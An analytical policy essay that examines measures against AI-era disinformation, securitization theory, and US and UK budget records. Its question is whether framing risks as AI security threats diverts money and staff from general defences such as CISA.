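| Measure | Works on fakes made without AI? | Evidence | Main cost |
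|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check labels | Yes | Good, from many experiments | Staff to check each claim |
| Media literacy | Yes | Good for short tips, mixed across countries | Small for tips, larger for school courses |
| Support for local news | Yes | Indirect | High, and continuing |
| Removing paid networks | Yes | Thin | Investigators at the platforms |
| Laws requiring disclosure of AI | No | No clear fall in campaigns' AI use | Enforcement, court challenges |
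| Detectors | No | Errors, especially on short posts | Software, and people to review its verdicts |
| Watermarks | No | Depends on cooperation by toolmakers | Small for each toolmaker |

Fact-check labels have the best measured results. In 2024 Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 28 per cent and willingness to share them by 25 per cent, with smaller effects among people who distrusted fact-checkers. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a media literacy measure, a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26 per cent, and some of the gain lasted for weeks, but they had no effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

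Bateman and Jackson found strong evidence that the decline of local news reduces civic knowledge and trust, but nobody had directly tested whether paying for more of it reduces belief in disinformation. Funding local news is also the most expensive of the four options, though a funder might still choose it for its other benefits.

Platforms can act against paid networks by finding and removing accounts that pretend to be independent people, whether a human or a model writes the posts. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* argues more broadly that most election risks are old and that technology companies already know some effective ways to reduce them. It is hard to show that removing these accounts affects voters, partly because the networks may achieve so little. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter and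 found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to it. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

### Labelling the tool

American states have mostly targeted AI itself. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six passed laws banning deceptive AI election content or requiring its disclosure. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for an effect of these laws on 12,977 candidates' websites, posts on X and emails. AI use rose from 2023 to 2025, and campaigns often failed to disclose it. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI overall, though they used slightly less in federal races. The laws mainly cover "materially deceptive" content, and much of the material was probably legal, so these results don't show whether the laws prevent the worst fakes.

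R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* points out that almost all of these laws protected candidates but ignored lies about the voting process. California's law covered such lies, but a federal judge put it on hold over free-speech concerns. A rule against giving voters a false polling date would apply to a photocopied leaflet as well as to a cloned voice.

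Detectors and watermarks (hidden signals that a toolmaker builds into generated content) also have limited reach. Anyone can choose a tool that adds no watermark. The text detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues used needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it cannot judge a short post. Neither method would catch true but misleading stories, such as those about vaccines.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed about 5,000 American and British participants headlines with various labels. Marking a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it a third as much as marking it "false" did. It did so even when the headline was true, which is a drawback of the AI label. If AI makes one fake in eight, a perfect system that labelled all of those would reduce belief by roughly 1/8 × 1/3, or 1/24, of what "false" labels on every fake would achieve. Fact-checkers would therefore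 do better if they could label more than about 4 per cent of all fakes. They may well not manage that, because human checking is slow, whereas software could attach AI labels automatically. The comparison also depends on AI's share of fakes, which has probably risen since 2024.

General measures against disinformation could not replace audits of chatbots, because no fact-checker sees people's private conversations with them, and removing false accounts would not help if the chatbot's own company were doing the persuading. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly send a chatbot the same questions and watch for a political shift in its answers.

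As in biology, there is little sign that work framed around AI has taken money from general defences against disinformation. Disclosure laws cost states little. Meta cited bias and excessive censorship when it ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and the federal government cut election-security work for political reasons that were also unrelated to AI.

### What the alarm costs

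Warnings about disinformation can do harm by making people doubt things that are true. Simon, Altay and Mercier raised this concern in 2023. Simon and Altay returned to it in 2025 in *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argued that talk of AI's outsized effect on elections could also lead to poor policy and divert attention from other harms.

In the most direct test, in 2022, John Ternovski, Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake and did not help them spot the fakes. In 2024 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch gave Americans messages stressing the danger of disinformation to democracy. The messages lowered satisfaction with democracy and raised support for restricting speech online.

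General measures against misinformation can also reduce trust in accurate information. In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and true claims. For someone who reads mostly accurate news, a small loss of trust in everything could outweigh a larger drop in belief in the few false stories they see.

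Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Politicians did this before generative AI, and Simon and his co-authors think partisanship affects whether people believe them more than the technology does. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that some voters may conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore". Both the fakes and the warnings could lead them to that conclusion. All of these experiments measured people's answers soon after a brief exposure, so nobody knows how much years of headlines have reduced trust. In the value-per-dollar formula, this loss of trust is part of the cost c, and a public campaign against "AI disinformation" would add to it even if the campaign's entire budget were new money.

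## What changes when a risk is called a security threat from AI

Besides reducing trust, a public warning can influence which defences a government considers buying. The main account of how this happens is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the "Copenhagen School" set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory explains how a danger comes to count as a security matter, whereas most earlier writers on security had asked how dangerous something was. Whether a danger counts depends less on the harm it does than one might expect. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept road deaths as a fact of life, but since 2001 they have fought terrorism with mass surveillance and wars.

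In securitization theory, someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, says that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state or the economy. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains permission for exceptional measures that bypass the normal rules. Suppose a minister tells parliament that AI-written malware could destroy the banking system, and asks for a secret programme exempt from the usual purchasing rules. She has securitized the issue if parliament agrees, but has made only a "securitizing move" if it doesn't.

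On this view, calling something a "security" issue is itself an act, like making a promise or naming a ship. The act can fail. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compares it to raising a bet, because leaders who stake their authority on a threat lose some of that authority if nobody follows them.

### Who has to be convinced

Later scholars thought the 1998 account gave too much power to the words. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, objected that the account concentrated on speeches by dominant figures and on the moment of speaking, and left out the longer history that makes an audience ready to believe them. Stritzel (2007) saw two theories in the account, one about the force of the word itself and one about a social process involving speakers, audiences and their circumstances.

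The audience is also hard to identify. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, discusses the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go ahead. The review calls a body with that power the "enabling audience". For funding decisions, this audience is usually a budget committee or a treasury, so polls showing public alarm about AI are weak evidence that funding will change. The review also finds no agreed test of when an audience has accepted a claim. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot.

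In Britain, security teams had used machine learning for years without much political interest. According to Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, some officials called the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 a "Sputnik moment", and ministers then began to merge AI and cybersecurity into a single policy area. Muller, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks that officials relied heavily on the visions of companies such as OpenAI, so companies selling the technology helped define the threat. But the practical result was milder than the rhetoric. She describes the National Cyber Security Centre's guidelines on building AI systems as pragmatic and focused on immediate weaknesses.

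### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Officials can also call something dangerous without claiming that it threatens anyone's survival. Researchers on climate policy therefore separate threat language from risk language, and both from ordinary politics, in which people openly weigh one good against another. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. The table follows that paper's version, and the hospital example in the last row is invented.

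| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the problem | Something is about to destroy what we value | Present conditions could lead to harm | A matter that governments can measure and adjust |
| Plan | Defend against the threat | Govern better and build resilience | Get the most benefit from limited means |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
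| Example | "A hostile state is using AI to cripple our hospitals" | "Weak logins leave hospitals exposed" | "Should this money buy security keys or nurses' hours?" |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press, and marked passages in them with thirty codes. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. They found both threat and risk language in the government texts, and only two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

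In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, "regulation" made up 20 per cent of codes and "militarization" under 2 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3 per cent and "militarization" 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

In their counts of codes that occur together, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was three times as common overall, but "regulation" still appeared in about 6 per cent of risk passages and 2 per cent of threat passages. "Militarization" appeared in between 2 and 3 per cent of both risk and threat passages, but in 7 per cent of adversary passages. In these texts, military language therefore goes with a named enemy more than with the word "threat".

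Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the government documents because these discussed AI together with security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the counts cannot show how common such language is. Long documents also weigh more in the totals. A national security commission would probably write about adversaries whatever the subject. Most importantly, they studied words and did not measure spending. They write that threat language can shift resources to strategic interests at the expense of other priorities, but they take this from the theory and do not test it.

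### What threat language favours

The theory predicts that if officials describe fraud, hacking, epidemics and disinformation as security threats from AI, they will favour action against adversaries, secrecy and new institutions, and neglect the maintenance of existing defences.

Calling a risk a security threat puts adversaries first because, as Wæver explains, security has traditionally meant a contest of wills in which one side tries to impose itself on another. He doubted that pollution fitted this pattern, since hardly anybody pollutes in order to defeat an enemy. Unpatched servers and stale classroom air don't fit it either. After outages with no known attacker, CISA's acting director complained that resilience was "perhaps forgotten", as one would expect from this theory. Wæver also reports a warning that thinking in terms of "us" and "them" distracts people from their own part in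 a problem. For example, a company that blames a breach on foreign hackers using AI has less reason to discuss its own weak passwords.

Secrecy hides the numbers a funder needs to compare measures. Economists could estimate the costs and benefits of Britain's fraud reimbursement rule because the regulator commissioned and published an evaluation. Outsiders cannot make such estimates for a classified programme. A new body, such as the White House AI task force, can also divert staff from the old defences even if all its money is new, because the specialists it wants usually already work in the agencies that maintain them.

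The evidence for the prediction is thin, and some of it points the other way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a state alarmed about AI-assisted biological weapons might tighten the screening of DNA orders, which would protect other countries too. The United States did roughly this in 2023 through the Biden order, in which they found risk language dominant. The case fits the narrower idea that risk language, unlike threat language, leads to general measures. But it is only one case, and the administration's politics could explain both the wording and the policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed a similar problem in their own study. Most of their threat-based texts came from President Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution.

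### "Less security, more politics"

Wæver concluded that people should usually try to move issues out of the security category. He had in mind Cold War Europe, where communist governments could call almost any contact with the West a security threat and then suppress it. Western advocates of détente, whose slogan he said might have been "less security, more politics!", tried to reassure those governments so that more of these contacts would count as normal politics.

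Writing about the environment, Buzan drew on Richard Moss's warning that the security label invites central action by powerful state organisations, and that such action is poorly suited to most environmental problems. Buzan preferred to treat pollution as an economic problem and make producers and consumers include its costs in their accounts. The British rule that makes banks refund fraud victims follows similar reasoning. It puts the cost on firms that can stop the payments, and it did not require anyone to claim that fraud threatened the survival of the state.

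The reply is that ordinary politics often fails to deal with real dangers. Some critics of the Copenhagen School say the climate crisis is serious enough to deserve the security label because nothing else would mobilise the necessary resources. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed this reply most fully in a dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023, and its abstract appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity, which he called "macrosecuritization failure". His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. No world body can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers, and they fail to act when they fear each other more than the common danger. Uchaev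 and Kvartalnov (2024) find in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far.

If Sears is right, returning pandemics to ordinary politics means relying on the budget process that has left cleaner air and standby vaccine factories unfunded. This objection is strong for rare catastrophes but much weaker for fraud, which costs voters money every month and which governments have managed to regulate without exceptional powers.

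Sears warned, however, that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse, because it turns attention back to rival states. He wanted "existential security" instead, which would protect humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, responded by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about the national security approach, noting that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated the convention. A minister could also call a pandemic a threat to everyone without mentioning AI, so the case for the security label is not automatically a case for the AI label.

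### Does one worry push out another?

Securitization makes an issue a top priority. Whether other issues get less attention as a result depends partly on whether people have a fixed amount of concern. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea of a "finite pool of worry" in 2006. In one of her examples, farmers in Argentina worried less about politics after a forecast made them worry more about the weather, although the political situation had not changed.

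The Covid pandemic provided a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and others found that people who worried more about Covid also tended to worry more about climate change, although public attention to climate change fell as attention shifted to Covid. People can apparently worry about several threats at once, even though their attention is limited.

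Hoes and Gilardi reached a similar result for AI. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for present harms, such as bias and misinformation, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

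One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

However, all the headlines were about AI, so we cannot tell from them whether worry about AI reduces interest in harms with other causes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important they found other societal issues, which is closer to a test of this, but the main text of their article does not report the results. They have published the data, so an analyst could check.

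Narayanan, once a prominent supporter of the distraction argument, has given it up. When the article appeared in 2025, he said that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and for other reasons. He added that the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other politically since 2023, despite their reluctance to work together. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, offer a little support for this. They rose from $570,000 over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after the most publicised warnings of extinction. But these camps are again both within AI, and both may have gained from the same public interest.

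Governments and experts may behave differently from survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Hoes said only that concern for the long term does not "automatically" come at the expense of the present (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, 2025).

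### Space in the news and on the agenda

News coverage is more strictly limited than worry, because a bulletin lasts a fixed number of minutes. In 1992 Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a "zero-sum" theory of the public agenda and tested it on the Gulf War, the recession and the American budget deficit. Zhu found that these issues gained attention partly at one another's expense. In studies of Swedish television news published in 2012, Monika Djerf-Pierre found that news of war and the economy crowded out news of the environment, but that coverage of one environmental problem tended to bring more coverage of others.

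Coverage of one issue therefore seems to increase coverage of others in the same category and reduce coverage of issues in other categories, so it matters how editors categorize a story. Treating "AI-powered phishing" as a cybersecurity story may lead to more reporting on passwords and patches. Treating it as an AI story may instead lead to more reporting on chatbots and job losses, and displace an article about patching.

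*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, describes how specialist offices handle many routine matters at the same time, while top leaders can deal with only a few. The FBI team that freezes stolen payments keeps working while a president talks about AI. Calling a risk a security threat moves it up to the top leaders, where it is more likely to crowd out other decisions that need a president, a cabinet or a floor vote, such as a large vaccine budget.

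The AI label can also spread without changing how money is spent. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports that American public companies had filed with the financial regulator. The share of companies listing AI among their risks rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024, which was seven times the 2022 share. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business. The researchers also read 444 statements about AI risk from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and mentions of cyberattacks and fraud were growing, but many statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. Lawyers may have added some of them only to protect the company from lawsuits.

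### Testing the label itself

The most useful experiment would describe the same threat to two groups, mention AI to only one, and ask both how they would spend money. No published study appears to have done all of this. Altay and Gilardi's test of headlines marked as AI-generated came close, but it measured belief in the headlines, not spending preferences. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. The public health version was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security version risked angering people who already doubted climate change, so a security label can put off some of the people a government needs to convince.

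A funder could cheaply run the missing experiment on whether the AI label attracts extra money or diverts it from general measures. Two groups would read the same bulletin about a wave of attacks on hospitals, with the words "using AI" added for one group. Each participant would then say how much the government should spend in total, and how to divide every $100 between general measures, such as backups and security keys, and AI-specific ones. A higher total in the AI group would suggest that the label attracts extra money, and a smaller share for general measures would suggest that it diverts money from them. If people's answers on the split had a standard deviation of $25, a realistic guess, then about 400 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of $5. Detecting a difference in the total would probably take a larger sample, because a few people would name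 enormous sums.

This test would measure what the public wants, which may differ from what a budget committee does. Repeating it with officials who prepare budgets would be more informative, but 800 of them would be hard to find.

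## Following the money in recent budgets

Opinion experiments measure only what people want a government to fund, so checking whether money was actually diverted requires budget records. U.S. records are detailed enough to do this line by line. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is the obvious place to start. It lost funding and about a third of its staff in the years when officials began describing AI as a major cyber threat.

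### How to read a budget for diversion

Each year, the president requests a sum for each line of the US budget, Congress enacts one, and the agency spends some or all of it. Requests get the most press coverage because they come first, but Congress often rejects them. For FY2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $495 million from the year before, and Congress cut it by $268 million. An analyst who relied on the request would have overstated the cut by 85 per cent. Agencies also report during the year how much they have committed, so analysts can check whether an administration is holding back money that Congress approved.

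Staff need to be counted separately from money, because an agency can keep most of its budget and still lose staff. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the FY2026 homeland security bill made the department's first staffing report the baseline for later increases and decreases in each programme. It also required notice to Congress of proposed transfers from one federal fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), a spending law can include binding instructions like these in the wording of a particular appropriation, at the end of a title, or at the end of the bill.

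Large transfers of money between programmes are easy to trace in budget documents. In FY2026 Congress broke up the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which had received $409 million the year before. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the office's funding went, including $84 million for a biological support programme that moved to the disaster agency FEMA. The listed sums total about $374 million, or 91 per cent of the old budget. If Congress had moved money on that scale from patching to AI projects, an analyst could probably trace it the same way.

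Congress also divides its annual spending among twelve bills, each with its own limit. CISA is in the homeland security bill, while the government's AI testing institute is in the bill for commerce, justice and science. A dollar cut from CISA can therefore go to the Coast Guard or airport security much more easily than to the AI institute.

Any of three findings would prove diversion: a notice moving money from a general programme to an AI-labelled one, a bill that pays for an AI line by cutting a general line under the same ceiling, or personnel records showing that people who used to test networks now work on AI. Such evidence also bounds the diversion fraction d. In a hypothetical case, suppose AI-labelled lines grew by $10 million, general lines under the same ceiling shrank by $4 million, and a transfer notice covers $1 million of that cut. Then d is between 0.1 and 0.4. The upper limit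 assumes that the general lines would otherwise have stayed level. If Congress had planned to raise them by $3 million and dropped the plan, d could be as high as 0.7.

### One request, five sizes of cut

The administration published its FY2027 request on 3 April 2026, and reporters and politicians have described its effect on CISA very differently.

| Change for CISA | Starting point | Where the figure comes from |
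|---|---|---|
| Down $707 million | Temporary FY2026 funding, scaled up to a full year | White House budget summary |
| Down $386 million (13.4%) | FY2025 total of $2,873 million | CISA's detailed request |
| Down $361 million | Apparently the operations account alone, in FY2025 | Another budget document |
| Down $118 million (4.5%) | FY2026 total of $2,605 million, enacted 27 days after the request | Congressional Research Service |
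| Up $109 million (4.6%) | The administration's own FY2026 request of $2,378 million | Congressional Research Service |

The $361 million can be reconstructed from the FY2027 request, which totals $2,487 million. Subtracting $420 million for equipment and $44 million for research leaves about $2,023 million for operations. Adding $361 million to that gives $2,384 million, which is probably also the source of the "$2.4 billion" that Cybersecurity Dive gave as CISA's whole FY2025 budget. The publication divided the $707 million by that figure to get a cut of roughly 30 per cent, but the cut is 25 per cent of the full FY2025 total.

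The $707 million figure is harder to explain. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* suggests that the documents may have used different comparison points. But a $707 million cut that leaves $2,487 million would have to start from $3,194 million, more than Congress gave CISA in either of the two previous years. The White House summary may have counted the cuts but not the additions. Some of those additions are transfers. For example, the research line rose from under $1 million to $44 million because the administration wanted to move weapons-of-mass-destruction research into CISA. Without that transfer, the agency's existing work would lose about $430 million compared with FY2025.

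The best figure for comparing years is $386 million, because it is the difference between two totals for the whole agency. Critics have generally preferred the largest figure. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) cites "over $700 million".

Congress has so far been more generous to CISA than the administration. The FY2026 law gave the agency $227 million more than the administration requested. For FY2027, House Republicans proposed $2.4 billion, which Democrats called a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. According to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, the same bill would move $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's "core mission functions", a shift towards general defence. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November.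 FY2027 funding is not final, and the government is running on temporary funding until 11 December.

Staff numbers have fallen proportionally much more than budgets. CISA's staff fell by 33 per cent between the end of FY2024 and March 2026, from 3,395 to 2,285, while its enacted budget fell by 9 per cent. Most of the drop appears after the end of FY2025, when CISA still had 3,178 people, probably because many federal employees who accepted a resignation offer in early 2025 stayed on the payroll until the end of September.

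### The reasons given

White House officials wrote that the FY2027 budget "refocuses CISA on its core mission" of protecting federal networks and helping operators of critical infrastructure. They accused the agency of censorship over its work with technology companies against election misinformation in 2020, and said some of its offices duplicated state programmes. None of these reasons refers to AI. CyberScoop found that the passage on the core mission was identical to the previous year's and included plans to close offices that no longer existed.

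The censorship complaint, whatever its merits, cannot account for the $386 million. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that CISA spent $2 million on countering information operations in 2023, about half of one per cent of that sum. Other observers suspect a political motive. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier American cyber policy, told McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that President Trump blamed the agency for his election troubles. Wider budget cuts are also part of the explanation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* describes cuts across many non-defence programmes that have nothing to do with computers.

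Stated reasons for budget cuts are not always the real ones, so it helps to check whether AI funding grew as CISA's budget shrank. In the Department of Homeland Security, it mostly did not. The FY2027 request would cut $33 million from the staffing line that includes the department's AI Corps, a team of specialists hired to bring AI into its work. The department's research arm would get $73.9 million for a line on cyber, infrastructure and resilience that includes AI security, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Even if all of that money had come from CISA, it would explain less than a fifth of CISA's cut.

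GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* finds that total civilian spending on cybersecurity rose by $168 million in FY2026, while CISA lost $268 million, and would fall back in FY2027. It raises the possibility that some work is moving into classified programmes. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether any of that work is labelled as AI.

The cuts have an opportunity cost even if AI did not cause them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the detailed request removes $19.3 million from the team that tests infrastructure operators' defences. This would mean about 240 fewer penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, or about $80,000 a test. At the average breach cost of roughly $6 million cited earlier, the tests would pay for themselves if one in 75 prevented a breach, though many of the operators are small and would lose less than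 the average. The request also cuts 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. Its increases, such as $66 million for monitoring federal networks and 53 more state coordinators, are general measures without an AI label.

### New AI duties for a smaller staff

The argument that AI work diverts resources from existing risks is stronger for staff time than for money. *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (PYMNTS, June 2026) described an agency facing many new AI mandates with a depleted workforce. Specialists cannot spend the same hours writing AI guidance and helping a water company with its passwords.

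How much time this takes depends on what the mandates require. One directive, issued on 10 June, came out of CISA's work on AI security, but it tells federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first instead of patching everything as fast as possible. That is good advice against any attacker, and it fits Verizon's finding that attackers keep returning to a small set of flaws. The staff who worked on the directive were therefore doing general defence, although their work was labelled AI security.

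*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead protector of AI models and data centres. CISA already performs this role for eight of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Adding a ninth without extra staff would take time from the other eight, which an analyst could document from work assignments.

The White House AI task force only partly supports the diversion claim. Its job is to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, yet *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group, and that experts warned the task force could stumble without it when dealing with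 infrastructure operators. This looks like a diversion of attention and authority, since a new body now leads on a subject that CISA would once have expected to handle. But if CISA has no part in the project, it is not lending it staff. An analyst would need to know where the task force's members worked before to show that it took people from general defences.

One staff move shows the difficulty. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* that the head of CISA's infrastructure security division left in June for the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. The division lost its leader, but the new post covers cybersecurity in general.

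If AI duties occupied 100 CISA employees full time (a hypothetical number), they would take up about 4 per cent of the March 2026 staff. Layoffs, buyouts and resignations removed 1,110 people, eleven times as many. AI work may be diverting staff time, and that would hurt more at an agency this short-staffed, but it cannot be the main reason that a small town finds nobody to call.

### AI as a reason to rebuild

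The threat from AI has also become an argument for hiring. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called it a gamechanger in September 2026 and said that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had promised to refill about 600 posts. That would raise staffing from 2,285 in March to about 2,885, close to the 2,865 positions in the FY2027 request. The hiring would therefore staff the smaller agency the administration wants rather than restore the old one, which had 3,732 funded positions.

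Members of Congress and their witnesses make the link explicitly. In June Sen. Mark Warner's office argued in a press release that the cuts left the country exposed to criminals and adversaries armed with AI tools, although his accompanying letter to Andersen did not mention AI. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony on AI-enabled cyber risk given to two House subcommittees in December, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". Both are examples of the wake-up call argument, which presents a danger as an AI risk but proposes a general remedy.

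It is doubtful that the argument has produced any money. The agreement that gave CISA $20 million for critical hires dates from January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) presented that money as a way to rehire some of the staff the agency had lost, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) described it as a disagreement between Congress and the administration over the agency's size. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that layoffs made during a government shutdown were invalid, and CISA took those employees back. Much of the rebuilding therefore began for reasons unrelated to AI.

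Meanwhile, CISA's services have continued to shrink. In late August 2026, when alarm about AI-found flaws was at its height, the agency dropped six types of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable" while the administration was asking for deeper cuts. The agency's October strategy schedules a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, avoided questions about budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing in November (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

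If the final FY2027 law gives CISA more than the $2,487 million requested, and Congress cites AI as the reason in the accompanying statement, that would be a documented case of concern about AI adding money to a general defence.

### The other budget lines

CISA is only one agency, and diversion of funds might be easier to find elsewhere. The table compares AI-labelled budget lines with general ones and marks each change.

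| Line | FY2024 and FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 proposals | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI institute (AI-labelled) | Up to $10m in FY2024 | Up to $10m | Parent department cut by 12.2% | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute (AI-labelled) | £100m to start in 2023, then about £66m a year | About £66m | Not comparable | Added |
| Homeland security AI Corps (AI-labelled) | Recruitment began in 2024 | Continued | $33m less than the FY2026 request, for a wider staff line | Unclear |
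| CISA, all work (general) | $2,873m in FY2025 | $2,605m | Request $2,487m; House $2.4bn | Cut for other reasons |
| State and local cyber grants (general) | $300m, then $100m | Programme extended | Not settled | Cut for other reasons |
| State and local information sharing (general) | Federal subsidy | Subsidy ended in October 2025 | Senate bill would restore it | Cut for other reasons |
| Public health preparedness grants (general) | $735m a year | $735m, after a request for nothing | Not settled | No change; proposed cut had other reasons |
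| Anti-fraud work at the FBI (general) | No separate sum | No separate sum | Senate: $11.5bn for the whole FBI | Unclear |
| CISA election security (general) | Funding for election information sharing ended | Congress restored it | Request closes the 14-person programme | Cut for other reasons |

No line in the table qualifies as "diverted", and for the United States the sums involved make large-scale diversion unlikely. The AI institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has a budget of up to $10 million, about a fortieth of the cut proposed for CISA. The institute could also lose funding, since MeriTalk reports that the administration asked to cut its parent, the Commerce Department, by 12.2 per cent. But departments can protect favoured offices, so the request does not show what would happen to the institute.

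Britain's institute is much better funded. The government set up its forerunner with £100 million in 2023, when ministers often spoke about the dangers of advanced AI, so the AI-risk label almost certainly brought in the money. It is not known how the Treasury would otherwise have used it. The institute does AI-specific work, testing whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The mark "added" means only that no general programme visibly paid for this work.

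State and local cyber grants fell from $300 million in FY2024 to $100 million in FY2025 on a schedule Congress had set in the infrastructure law of November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Because interest in AI was growing as the grants fell, a chart of the two trends would look like diversion, so an analyst should read the original law before drawing that conclusion.

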